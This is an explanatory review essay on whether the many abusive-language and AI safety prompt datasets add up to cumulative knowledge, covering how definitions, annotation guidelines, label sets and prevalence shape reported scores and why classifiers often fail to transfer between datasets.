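# Do the many separate datasets on toxicity, hate and misuse add up to cumulative safety knowledge?

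## What harm datasets are and what cumulative knowledge would require

A harm dataset is a collection of texts or prompts that researchers assemble to detect, measure or reduce harmful language or harmful behaviour by AI models. Most come from two research traditions. The older one studies what people write online. Its abusive-language datasets contain posts labelled, for example, "hateful" or "offensive", which researchers use to train and test classifiers, programs that assign such labels to new posts. The newer one studies large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its safety prompt datasets contain inputs, such as requests a model should refuse, which researchers use to test how the model responds.

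Work on abusive language grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets, all from 2016 to 2020. They write that a reliable detector could help measure how much abuse circulates, moderate platforms, and find victims who need support. Safety datasets began a little later. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, date the first ones to mid-2018, when researchers tested for gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Most of the growth in safety datasets came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

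Researchers have published several hundred harm datasets. Whether the results build on one another depends on how researchers turn individual posts or prompts into the numbers they report in papers.

### From a post to a published score

Suppose a research group wants to detect hateful remarks about people's origins. It searches a social media site for the word "islanders" and finds a post such as this: "Typical islanders, too lazy to run a bus on time." Researchers usually collect abusive posts through keyword searches like this one. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 abusive-language datasets and found that 73 used keyword search and 70 included data from X (formerly Twitter). Keyword search finds more abuse than random sampling would, but it misses posts that misspell the chosen terms or express hostility without them.

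Three annotators then read the post and label it using annotation guidelines, the written instructions for when to apply each label. The guidelines turn the construct, the explicitly defined thing the dataset should measure, into rules a person can follow. Here the rule might be that a post is hateful if it ascribes a bad trait to everyone from a place. Two annotators mark the post as hateful, the third reads it as a complaint about buses, and the majority decides. Under guidelines that required a threat, the same post would have been labelled harmless.

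A later reader often cannot reconstruct this step. Vidgen and Derczynski found detailed guidelines for only 16 of the 63 datasets they reviewed; 20 had a brief summary and 27 had neither. The descriptions of only three datasets suggested that annotators saw the whole conversation around a post, which they would need to tell whether the writer was an islander making a joke.

The group trains its classifier on most of the posts and keeps back 1,000 for testing. The annotators labelled 400 of these as hateful. The invented results look like this:

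| | Labelled hateful | Labelled not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 300 | 75 | 375 |
| Classifier lets it pass | 100 | 525 | 625 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly positive, which in practice means the annotators labeled them positive. Here it is 300 out of 375, or 80%. Recall is the share of positive posts that the classifier flags, here 300 out of 400, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), which is 0.77. If the group releases the test posts with a fixed task and this scoring rule, so that others can compare their systems, it has made a benchmark. The group then reports in its paper that its classifier detects hate speech with an F1 of 0.77.

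That number depends heavily on the mix of posts. Prevalence is the share of items that are truly positive, and in the test set it is 40%. That is close to the average of 36.7% abusive content across the 63 datasets in the 2020 review, but Vidgen and Derczynski put the share on real platforms at probably below 1%. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, ran on 100,000 posts of which 1,000 were hateful, it would catch 750 of them and wrongly flag 12,375 others. Recall would still be 75%, but precision would drop from 80% to about 6%, and F1 to about 0.11. A very high prevalence inflates the score instead. In an example from Vidgen and Derczynski, a dataset is 70% hate speech, so a program that flags everything reaches 70% precision and 100% recall. That program has learned nothing, yet its F1 would be 0.82, higher than the invented classifier's.

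### From a prompt to a safety claim

In the safety tradition, a dataset usually begins with a sentence that somebody makes up. A mild example, invented here, is "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 datasets and found that about half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers themselves. Others use templates, which replace "flatmate" with "sister" or "colleague" to turn one idea into dozens of prompts. A newer practice is to have language models generate the whole dataset, as was done for 21 of the 102 datasets in the review that were released from 2023 on.

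The group files the prompt under a heading such as "privacy", sends it to a model along with 199 others, and passes the responses to a judge. The judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each response counts as harmful. Suppose the model replies that snooping is wrong, then explains how messages synchronise between devices. A rule that searches for refusal phrases would mark this answer as safe, while a person looking for usable instructions might mark it as harmful. If the judge finds 14 of the 200 responses harmful, the attack success rate is 7%. A second model scores 11%, and the group concludes that the first is safer.

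A real benchmark has the same parts on a larger scale. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, from a consortium of industry and academic researchers, defines 13 categories of hazard and supplies 43,090 prompts made from templates, a grading system, and a sample report on more than a dozen chat models. The prompts cover seven of the 13 categories, so a good grade is evidence about roughly half of the hazard categories the benchmark defines. Readers can easily forget this when they see the grade on its own.

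The gap between a grade and what people take it to mean is a matter of validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) frames this as whether a score can serve as a defensible proxy for the real phenomenon. The 7% describes fairly well how one model answered 200 sentences on one day. It is a less reliable guide to how the model would treat someone who asks in their own words, or who brings up the flatmate's messages after ten minutes of other talk.

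### Five questions about accumulation

Knowledge is cumulative when later studies can start from what earlier ones established. For harm datasets, that comes down to five questions.

1. Can readers compare the results? An F1 of 0.77 from one group and 0.85 from another tells us which classifier is better only if both groups meant the same thing by hate speech, used similar posts and scored them in the same way.
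2. Do the results hold on new data? A classifier that recognises the remark about islanders ought to recognise a similar remark about mountain villagers, on a different site.
3. Do later studies use earlier ones? A citation in the introduction is weak evidence of this. Running the old dataset, extending it or testing its main finding is stronger.
4. Can other researchers repeat the results? They would need the same posts or prompts, and also the same model and the same judge.
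5. Do researchers find errors and correct them? Vidgen and Derczynski recount a case from a highly cited dataset of racist and sexist tweets by Waseem and Hovy. Wiegand and colleagues discovered that two accounts had written 70% of the sexist tweets and that a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well there by learning the habits of a few people. Somebody found the flaw, which is half of what the question asks; the other half is whether those who relied on the old scores revised them.

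The number of datasets does not show whether they add up to cumulative knowledge. Two hundred datasets could measure the same few things repeatedly, in which case researchers would know those things very well, or they could measure two hundred different things once each. Nor is every dataset a separate set of observations, since ten of the 59 safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues list for 2024 took all their entries from older ones. Solanke (2026), who catalogues 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, concludes that more benchmarks do not automatically produce more reliable evidence, and regards fragmentation, rather than scarcity, as the main problem.

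Even so, the datasets need not resemble each other. Wang and colleagues call their diversity "natural and unavoidable". They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's idea of an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture of a social phenomenon that emphasizes what the observer considers important and plays down the rest. They argue that any definition of hate speech is an ideal type, so no dataset will ever be complete, and its makers should write down their assumptions and fit the evaluation to the purpose. They contrast this with a 2021 review by Poletto and colleagues, which argued for shared frameworks and common benchmarks.

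There are also practical reasons for datasets to differ. A profanity filter and a racism detector need different training data. Each language needs its own datasets, and the 2020 review found none in Farsi or Russian. There is no reason to expect a Bengali dataset on religious hatred to agree with an English one on insults between gamers.

But the argument from ideal types justifies only differences that the makers chose and recorded, and Wang and colleagues themselves found that 23 of their 135 datasets report no definition. Vidgen and Derczynski add that two teams may address the same task, even with the same annotation scheme, but apply the scheme so differently that their data cannot sensibly be pooled. Researchers can study different things without hindering accumulation, but undocumented differences in how they measure the same thing do hinder it, because a later reader cannot tell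 whether two results disagree or concern different things.

### How many datasets there are

The catalogues' totals differ widely. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) also searched for datasets, covering hateful communication of every kind. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed hate speech datasets in eight languages, 75 in total according to Wang and colleagues.

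| Catalogue | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and Derczynski | Public abusive-language datasets, 2016–2020 | 63 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Hate speech datasets in eight languages | 75 |
| Wang and colleagues | Abusive-language datasets in 36 languages, to early 2025 | 135 |
| Yu, Sen and colleagues | Hateful-communication datasets, shared or not, to March 2022 | 492 |
| Röttger and colleagues | Open text datasets on language model safety, to December 2024 | 144 |
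| Solanke | AI safety benchmarks, 2018–2026 | 195 |
| Yu, Engelmann and colleagues | A sample of AI safety benchmarks | 210 |

Inclusion rules account for much of the spread. The 2020 review included only datasets that other researchers could obtain. Yu, Sen and colleagues had no such requirement. Of the 492 datasets they included, 251 were described as available in the papers, and they were able to access 230, so requiring access would have cut their total by more than half.

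The number of datasets also depends on what is counted as one dataset. Vidgen and Derczynski split a dataset into several if its parts came from different platforms or languages. Wang and colleagues counted ETHOS, which has two sources, as one dataset, but they counted relabelled versions of a dataset in addition to the original. They also started from a community catalogue of 124 papers, which grew out of the 2020 review, and added only what appeared on the first three pages of Google Scholar searches for work from 2023 on, so a dataset that ranked low in those searches had little chance of being included.

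Reviews of safety datasets differ in what they count as safety. Röttger and colleagues define it broadly, including 33 datasets on social bias and 23 on moral and social values, but leave out images and code. Solanke includes SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and a benchmark of financial reasoning, and gives no explicit rule for inclusion. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "adversarial" as well as "safety". They then coded benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped revealing new methodological patterns, at about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. Their total is therefore not an estimate of how many safety benchmarks exist.

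The lists overlap, so adding their totals would count some datasets more than once. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, appears in both *SafetyPrompts* and the sample of 210, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written toxic statements, appears in both that sample and Solanke's catalogue. The figures support only a rough estimate of several hundred abusive-language datasets, fewer than half of which may be accessible, and well over a hundred open safety datasets by the end of 2024.

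The catalogues disagree about the recent trend too. Röttger and colleagues count nine safety datasets up to 2020, 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024, and they expected another record in 2025. Solanke finds a peak of 57 in 2023, an 18% fall in 2024, which implies about 47, and a steeper fall in 2025. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* interprets the decline as the start of a shift from making benchmarks to curating them.

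The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence for the 2023 surge, which both catalogues show. A catalogue gains fewer new entries when researchers publish less, but also when its compiler has fallen behind, and without a stated search method readers can't tell which happened. A November 2025 audit of Solanke's catalogue covered 176 benchmarks and the 2026 version held 195, so the compiler was still adding entries, though some of them were new in 2026. *SafetyPrompts* has other biases. It gathered 51 datasets from suggestions by researchers and practitioners, and anyone promoting a new dataset had an incentive to suggest it. Another 49 came from following references in known papers, a method that, as Wang and colleagues point out, favours older work and so would tend to hide recent growth. The two catalogues therefore don't settle whether researchers began to publish fewer new datasets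 after 2023, and even on Solanke's figures the total number of datasets kept growing.

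## How definitions and labels differ between datasets

Two teams can label the same post differently without either making a mistake, because they may use different definitions, guidelines, annotators, label sets or methods of combining votes.

### Definitions

The invented remark about islanders who are too lazy to run a bus on time could be labelled differently depending on the dataset's definition. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, set out the definitions behind six English datasets. The definition for HatEval, a set of tweets about immigrants and women, counts associating origin with laziness as hate speech, so the remark would qualify if the islanders were immigrants. Waseem and Hovy list eleven criteria, one of which is a negative stereotype of a minority, so under that criterion it matters whether the islanders are a minority. Davidson,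 Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members, so an annotator would have to guess what the writer meant.

Fortuna and colleagues found no definitions for Toxkaggle, a large set of Wikipedia comments with labels such as "toxic" and "insult". They assumed that its makers, Google's Jigsaw unit, used the same definitions as for Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, where a toxic comment is one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

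Definitions also differ on who can be a target. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) compares the definitions used in six widely used datasets. Two include insults to dominant groups, such as white men, two exclude them and two don't specify. Definitions also differ on what is exempt. Of the four definitions compared in *To Jev or Not?* (2026), one exempts posts that report or reject hate, another exempts quoted lyrics and slurs used within the group, a third exempts counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, and the fourth doesn't mention exemptions.

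*Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compares how 23 papers from computing and the social sciences relate these four terms. The papers contradict each other. Poletto and colleagues, in their 2021 review, use "toxic" and "abusive" as synonyms, but the organisers of a 2021 competition on finding toxic passages treat abusive language as one part of toxic language. Fortuna and colleagues describe toxicity and abuse as types of offensive speech, whereas Risch and colleagues treat offensive speech as a type of toxicity.

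Some of this evidence is weak. The relation from the 2021 competition comes from one sentence in an error analysis, and loose wording there may not have affected any labels. But the terms are easy to confuse. In their table of definitions, Pachinger and colleagues list a phrase from Davidson and colleagues (2017) as that paper's definition of *offensive* speech, but the paper uses it for *hate speech*.

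Wang and colleagues found that 71 of their 135 datasets adopt an earlier definition of hate speech, 41 state their own and 23 give none. But Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, compared 28 datasets and report that most document what the individual labels mean but not the concept behind them. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that very few computer science papers on hate speech say which definition they adopt. These findings differ partly because they count different things. Wang and colleagues looked only at papers that introduce a dataset, and they counted any explicit statement of what hate speech is. Many other papers only use an existing dataset and can easily omit its definition.

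### Guidelines that enforce one view or record many

Datasets that share a definition can still have labels that mean different things, because annotation guidelines differ in how they treat annotators' own opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one view, whatever they think themselves, while under descriptive guidelines they give their own view. A platform that wants a classifier to enforce its rules needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher who studies what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. They write that most dataset makers have chosen neither, so their labels mix the rules with the annotators' opinions in unknown proportions.

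They tested the difference on 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset, with three randomly formed groups of 20 annotators. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The other two judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

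| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| The criteria question and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The criteria question and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given only a short definition agreed no more than annotators given none. The experiment was small, with 200 posts and one set of guidelines, but the gap was very wide. This matters for the 71 datasets with a borrowed definition, because if their makers copied the definition without the detailed guidelines, their annotators may have applied 71 different standards.

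High agreement figures also need careful interpretation. *HateDay* (2024) used a random sample of tweets from a single day and gave its 36 annotators extensive prescriptive guidelines and a training round. All three annotators of a tweet agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets in a random sample are harmless, and people agree easily about those.

Detailed guidelines also have a practical limit. Berlin and Swanda, both at Cisco, wrote a long rulebook for each of several categories of harm in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026). The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Human annotators applied the full rulebooks to 392 conversations based on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For non-violent crime, three annotators failed to agree on the user's intent in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for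 three language models using the same rulebook. Berlin and Swanda think rules this long exceed what a person can keep in mind, so people fall back on intuition.

The same study shows that safety prompt datasets have the problem too. It used one model to label the conversations under six definitions, four of them published by companies and industry groups, and compared the resulting labels with each other and with human labels. On non-violent crime, two sets of labels disagreed on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the pair. A definition of one short paragraph cannot settle whether the category covers copyright infringement, drug manufacture or hacking. HarmBench itself has named categories, but its paper and repository give no criteria for separating them.

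Hate speech labels differed between definitions in only 3 to 20 of every 1,000 conversations, which Berlin and Swanda attribute to the category's tight boundaries. A simpler explanation is that HarmBench has no hate speech category, so few of the conversations would have included anything on which the labels could differ.

### Annotators and the screens they see

Annotators with different backgrounds label posts differently. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to rate random comments as toxic. Later users could account for these differences if a dataset described its annotators, but Wang and colleagues found no demographic information for 78 of their 135 datasets.

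The layout of a labelling task can also change the labels, even when the definitions stay the same. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people relabel 3,000 tweets from the Davidson dataset. Everyone read the same kind of tutorial with the same definitions, but they were randomly assigned to five versions of the task. Annotators marked hate speech 26.8% of the time when a single screen offered "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither", and 33.5% of the time when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. The difference comes from the order and number of screens. Neither figure estimates how common hate speech is in the full dataset, because the study deliberately oversampled contested tweets. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use the single screen, because it takes fewer clicks.

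Researchers increasingly use language models to label data. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models under 12 versions of the task. The versions varied the order of the questions, whether tweets came singly or in groups of six, and whether the model also had to state its confidence. Although the definitions stayed the same, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

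Much of that spread comes from the choice of model, with GPT-5.4 averaging 18.6% and the older GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. But the design of the task also mattered more for the models than for people. The estimated share of hate speech or offensive language had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points across designs for the models, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points across the five human versions. This is hard to notice because each model is very consistent with itself. When Reiter and colleagues repeated a run with nothing changed, the median kappa was 0.91. A team that checks its labels by rerunning the model will therefore find them stable, even if a second team with another model and prompt gets different labels that are equally stable.

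### Merged votes and label sets

If only one of three annotators marks a post as hateful, its label depends on how the team handles disagreement. The post is labelled not hateful under majority rule and hateful if one vote is enough, and it is dropped if the team discards disputed posts. Wang and colleagues found these practices or similar ones: 48 datasets use a simple majority, 27 bring in additional annotators, eight hold meetings to resolve disputes, nine drop disputed items and a few set their own threshold. The rule makes a large difference in the Davidson dataset, where a majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all of them did so for only 1.3%.

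The right rule depends on the guidelines. If annotators were supposed to apply one shared view, a dissenting vote is probably an error, and a majority vote corrects it. But if they were asked for their own views, dissent is part of the data, and merging the labels removes it. Datasets usually omit the reasons for votes too. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators rarely record which guideline they applied to an item, and proposes that they should.

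The last decision is which labels to offer. Of the 135 datasets, 34 use a yes-or-no label, 24 use several mutually exclusive categories, and 54 arrange labels in a hierarchy, usually with a yes-or-no question at the top. Davidson and colleagues chose exclusive categories, so a tweet that is both hateful and offensive counts only as hateful. Kern and colleagues thought this too restrictive and let their annotators choose both.

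Teams also change their set of labels while building a dataset. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that annotators for a Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues chose among seven labels: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. Bäumler and colleagues list only four for the final dataset: abusive, hateful, normal and spam. Researchers cannot use those four to pick out the tweets that annotators found aggressive.

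### One dataset, three tasks

The Davidson dataset shows how much the choice of labels can change a score. Crowd workers sorted tweets found by searching Twitter for terms from a hate speech lexicon. Khurana and colleagues report that 5.8% of the 24,802 tweets are labelled hateful, 77.4% offensive and 16.8% neither. Many later users need a yes-or-no label, so they have to decide how to treat the large offensive category. The table below is calculated from those shares, and its last column gives the F1 score of a program that flags every tweet.

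| What counts as positive | Positive tweets | Prevalence | F1 when everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful only | about 1,440 of 24,802 | 5.8% | 0.11 |
| Hateful only, with offensive tweets removed | about 1,440 of 5,600 | 26% | 0.41 |
| Hateful or offensive | about 20,600 of 24,802 | 83% | 0.91 |

Every row uses the same tweets and the same original votes, yet a useless program scores 0.11 in one version and 0.91 in another. A perfect classifier for the merged version would be a very poor detector of hate speech, because only about seven of every 100 tweets it flagged would be hateful.

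Some researchers merge the "hate" and "offensive" labels. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) trained and tested models on sixteen datasets in four languages. One of these, AHSD, is the Davidson dataset. They cite the 2017 paper for it, and its 24,783 tweets match one of the two sizes in circulation. To give all sixteen datasets the same two labels, they counted both "hate" and "offensive" as "Hate", so their table lists AHSD as 83% hateful.

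They say openly that merging different categories is a simplification, that it may inflate apparent recall where the original positive class was broader, and that readers should remember this when they compare datasets. The caveat is fair. But it sits beside the description of the data, and a reader who sees only the results will find models scoring about 0.92 on AHSD. (The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for each of the two labels, which a program that flags everything could not push above 0.5.)

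Davidson and colleagues' own classifier had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61 on the hateful class, which gives an F1 of 0.51. Newer models are probably better, but the gap between 0.51 and the 0.92 from nine years later doesn't measure by how much, because the 0.92 measures how well a model separates unpleasant tweets from harmless ones. Davidson and colleagues built their dataset to keep hateful and merely offensive language apart, and they warned that people who conflate the two will wrongly regard many others as hate speakers.

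Fortuna and colleagues made the same merge in 2020 but called the result "toxicity". Renaming it takes no extra work and lets readers see that the task has changed.

### What the classes contain

Researchers can compare datasets by their posts as well as by their names and definitions. Fortuna and colleagues did this with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They removed usernames, hashtags and common function words from each post and averaged the vectors of the remaining words. They then averaged the post vectors in each class to get one vector for, say, "hate speech" in HatEval, and measured the distances between the class vectors.

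Davidson's "hate speech" was close to HatEval's "hate speech" and Toxkaggle's "identity hate", as the names suggest, but further from the hate speech class made by combining Waseem and Hovy's racist and sexist tweets. "Sexism" in Waseem and Hovy and "misogyny" in AMI, a dataset about hostility to women, were expected to be equivalent. Yet the sexist tweets were closer to Toxkaggle's general "toxic" class, and the misogynous tweets were close to what Davidson's annotators had called merely "offensive". "Toxicity" in Toxkaggle and "aggression" in TRAC, a set of Facebook posts, were far apart, although both are umbrella terms for hostile language.

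An average of word vectors mostly captures vocabulary and subject. Wikipedia editors and Twitter users argue about different things, so the averages for two classes can be far apart even if both datasets used the same labeling rules. The distances therefore do not prove that definitions differ, but they do show that a shared name is a poor guide to whether two classes contain similar text, which matters to anyone who wants to pool them.

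Khurana and colleagues tested more directly whether a classifier trained on a dataset follows that dataset's definition. They broke each of the six definitions into parts, such as which groups can be targets and whether stereotypes or incitement to violence count. They extended HateCheck, a test set of short, deliberately obvious sentences, and adjusted the correct answers to fit each definition. They trained two kinds of language model on each dataset. Because the test sentences were so simple, they expected the models to be at least 80% accurate on whatever a definition explicitly covers.

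Most of the classifiers fell short. Those trained on Davidson's tweets did well on incitement to violence but only moderately on insulting groups, which the definition also names. Those trained on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, missed most of the hateful sentences. Classifiers trained on invented posts, written to fool earlier classifiers, did best, but even they flagged attacks on white people, whom the definition excludes.

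The likely causes arise at different steps in making the datasets. Waseem and Hovy's dataset has very few relevant posts, since 0.8% of the training data mentions trans people and annotators labelled only two of those posts as sexist. For Davidson, HateXplain and Founta, the label set was part of the problem, since removing the middle category and retraining the models raised accuracy on most aspects.

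HateCheck makes the datasets look somewhat worse than they are, because its sentences are tidier than tweets and a classifier trained on tweets may fail on the unfamiliar style. The dataset with the best results shares authors with HateCheck, although the two have very little text in common. Even so, a user who chose one of these datasets for its definition would often have got data that didn't match it.

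### Shared definitions or documented viewpoints

Several of these researchers conclude that the field needs common definitions. Bäumler and colleagues want definitions to be as consistent as possible, because classifiers are hard to compare or use on other data when the same label has different meanings. Fortuna and colleagues advise against new categories for concepts that already have a name, and ask anyone who adds one to show how it relates to the others. Pachinger and colleagues call for exact working definitions and lists of compatible datasets.

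Wang and colleagues treat every definition of hate speech as a deliberate simplification and think the search for a single one is misguided. Antisemitic conspiracy theories, for instance, often contain no slurs, so a definition built around explicit insults will miss them. Platform rules also change, as Meta's and X's have on transphobic speech. In principle there could be as many conceptions of hate speech as there are datasets, each valid in its own context, so Wang and colleagues ask for documentation instead of agreement. *xList-Hate* (2026) also starts from the observation that legal, institutional and scholarly definitions differ in scope and threshold.

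Those who defend multiple definitions are right that datasets serve different purposes. A classifier built around Belgian law, for example, might have to treat language as a protected characteristic. But many datasets are built for much the same purpose, to train a general detector of English-language abuse, and the teams building them could share a definition.

A harder problem for the pluralists is that the labels may not reflect the documented viewpoint, so a reader who relies on the documentation can misunderstand the data. Davidson and colleagues published a definition that does not exempt hatred of women, but their crowd workers tended to label racist and homophobic posts as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive. The researchers described this as a bias.

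Advocates of shared definitions face the same difficulty. If labels depart this far from definitions, ten teams could adopt the same definition and still produce incompatible datasets. Khurana and colleagues found that classifiers did no better on another dataset's hateful posts when the two datasets had similar definitions. The evidence suggests that the definition is one of the weaker influences on a label, although both camps emphasize it heavily. A later user would learn more from full guidelines, individual votes, and separate answers to narrower questions, such as whether a post threatens someone or names a group. *xList-Hate* takes this last approach, which would let a user with a different definition recombine the answers without relabelling the posts.

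This also gives a way to tell legitimate differences from accidents. Reasonable people disagree about whether insults to dominant groups or reclaimed slurs should count, and either choice is harmless once it is documented. An accident is a label that contradicts the dataset's own rules. In Toxkaggle, "obscene" and "insult" are subtypes of "toxic", but Fortuna and colleagues found 317 obscene comments and 301 insults without the "toxic" label. In another dataset, which counts attacks on men as hate, Khurana and colleagues found one post calling men trash that was labelled "hate" and two similar posts that were not.

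Many cases fall in between because the rules are not detailed enough to decide them. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a classifier disagreed with the official label, and judged the label problematic in 335 of them. Those 335 posts make up about 17% of the whole test set, and nobody checked the posts on which the classifier and label agreed. Some of the 335 labels are surely mistakes. In other cases, the reviewers may draw the line between offensive and hateful differently than the original annotators did. HateXplain's published definition specifies little beyond the target groups, so it cannot settle who is right.

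*Explain the Flag* (2026) presents a system that detects hate speech in several languages and explains its decisions. When the researchers looked for test data, they found that a large French collection pooled from earlier datasets labelled many posts as hateful that were merely aggressive under their definition. Its English counterpart failed to label as hateful tweets that plainly demeaned people for their identity. The researchers could not tell whether the labels reflected errors, inconsistencies or a different idea of hate speech, so they set them aside and had people label the texts again.

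## Whether classifiers trained on one dataset work on another

Researchers usually test a classifier on posts set aside from the dataset they trained it on. The test and training posts come from the same keyword searches, have the same annotators and sometimes share authors, so a classifier may score well only because it has learned patterns specific to that dataset. Cross-dataset evaluation, in which researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another, is the most direct test of whether learning carries over. A classifier that has learned to recognise hate speech in general should also do well on posts that a different team collected and labelled.

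### The first cross-dataset tests

Most classifiers did badly on datasets they weren't trained on. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed the studies that had tested this since 2018. These studies usually measured performance by macro-F1, given here out of 100. Gröndahl and colleagues found that two kinds of neural network lost more than 30 points when trained on one Twitter dataset and tested on another. Swamy and colleagues found that BERT, a general language model adapted to a task with further training, lost between 2 and 30 points across four datasets.

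Some of these losses arose because the original scores were too high. Arango and colleagues re-examined two classifiers considered state of the art on Waseem and Hovy's racist and sexist tweets. One classifier's developers had extracted features from the training and test posts together. The other's had duplicated posts from the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets. Both classifiers scored about 30 points lower on HatEval's tweets about immigrants and women.

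Classifiers trained on one dataset sometimes worked well on another. Wiegand and colleagues trained classifiers on the Wikipedia comments in Toxkaggle, on Founta's tweets and on an older collection of hostile messages, and each classifier scored above 70 on the other two datasets. Scores involving datasets outside this group were around 60 or lower. Similar search terms can also explain good transfer. Swamy and colleagues found that classifiers transferred well in both directions between Founta's tweets and a set of offensive tweets collected by Zampieri and colleagues, but the two teams had used similar terms to find their tweets.

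The studies disagreed about what makes a dataset good to train on. Swamy and colleagues credited a high share of abusive posts. Wiegand and colleagues found the lowest share in the two best training sets they tested, and credited those sets' less biased sampling and more explicit abuse. In 2021, Fortuna and colleagues ran a larger experiment covering 1,698 classifiers. According to *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023), the experiment showed that the type of model matters as well as the dataset, that a classifier must do well on its own dataset before it can do well on others, and that inconsistent class definitions hurt transfer.

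### Why classifiers fail to transfer

Suppose a group trains a classifier on tweets it found by searching for "islanders", then tests it on forum posts about mountain villagers. The classifier could fail for several reasons.

The training and test datasets may define toxicity or hate differently. A classifier that correctly applies the definition it was trained on is then marked wrong wherever the two definitions disagree, and improving the classifier can't fix this.

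If a dataset is collected by keyword search and most of its posts containing "islanders" are hateful, a classifier trained on it may learn to flag the word itself. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) report a real case in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, where a classifier trained only on HateXplain labelled a friendly birthday greeting as sexist because it contained swear words. A classifier trained on many datasets labelled the greeting correctly.

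A few authors or topics may dominate a dataset. According to Yin and Zubiaga, a few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and these accounts appeared in both the training and the test posts. Arango and colleagues confirmed that two well-known classifiers had overfitted to these users' style. "Football" and "announcer" were also among the words most strongly associated with hate in that dataset, but they would not help a classifier find hate speech in a discussion of immigration.

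Classifiers can fail on a new dataset even when it comes from the same platform, so differences between platforms in slang, spelling and post length don't fully explain the failures. Antypas and Camacho-Collados used only English tweets, and one of their classifiers scored 87 on a dataset about sexism but 52 on another that was also largely about sexism.

These causes are hard to separate because two datasets usually differ in several ways at once. *To Jev or Not?* notes this problem in its own transfer results, which therefore cannot be used to tell how much of a loss comes from differences in definitions.

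### How prevalence alone changes a score

The invented classifier for hateful remarks about origin lost most of its precision when hateful posts became rare, and such a loss can be calculated exactly. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% (it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts) has a precision of 94% when half the posts are hateful. If only 1% of 10,000 posts are hateful, it catches 80 of the 100 hateful posts and wrongly flags 495 harmless ones, so its precision is 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

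In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 86 |
| 10% | 64% | 71 |
| 1% | 14% | 24 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 9 |

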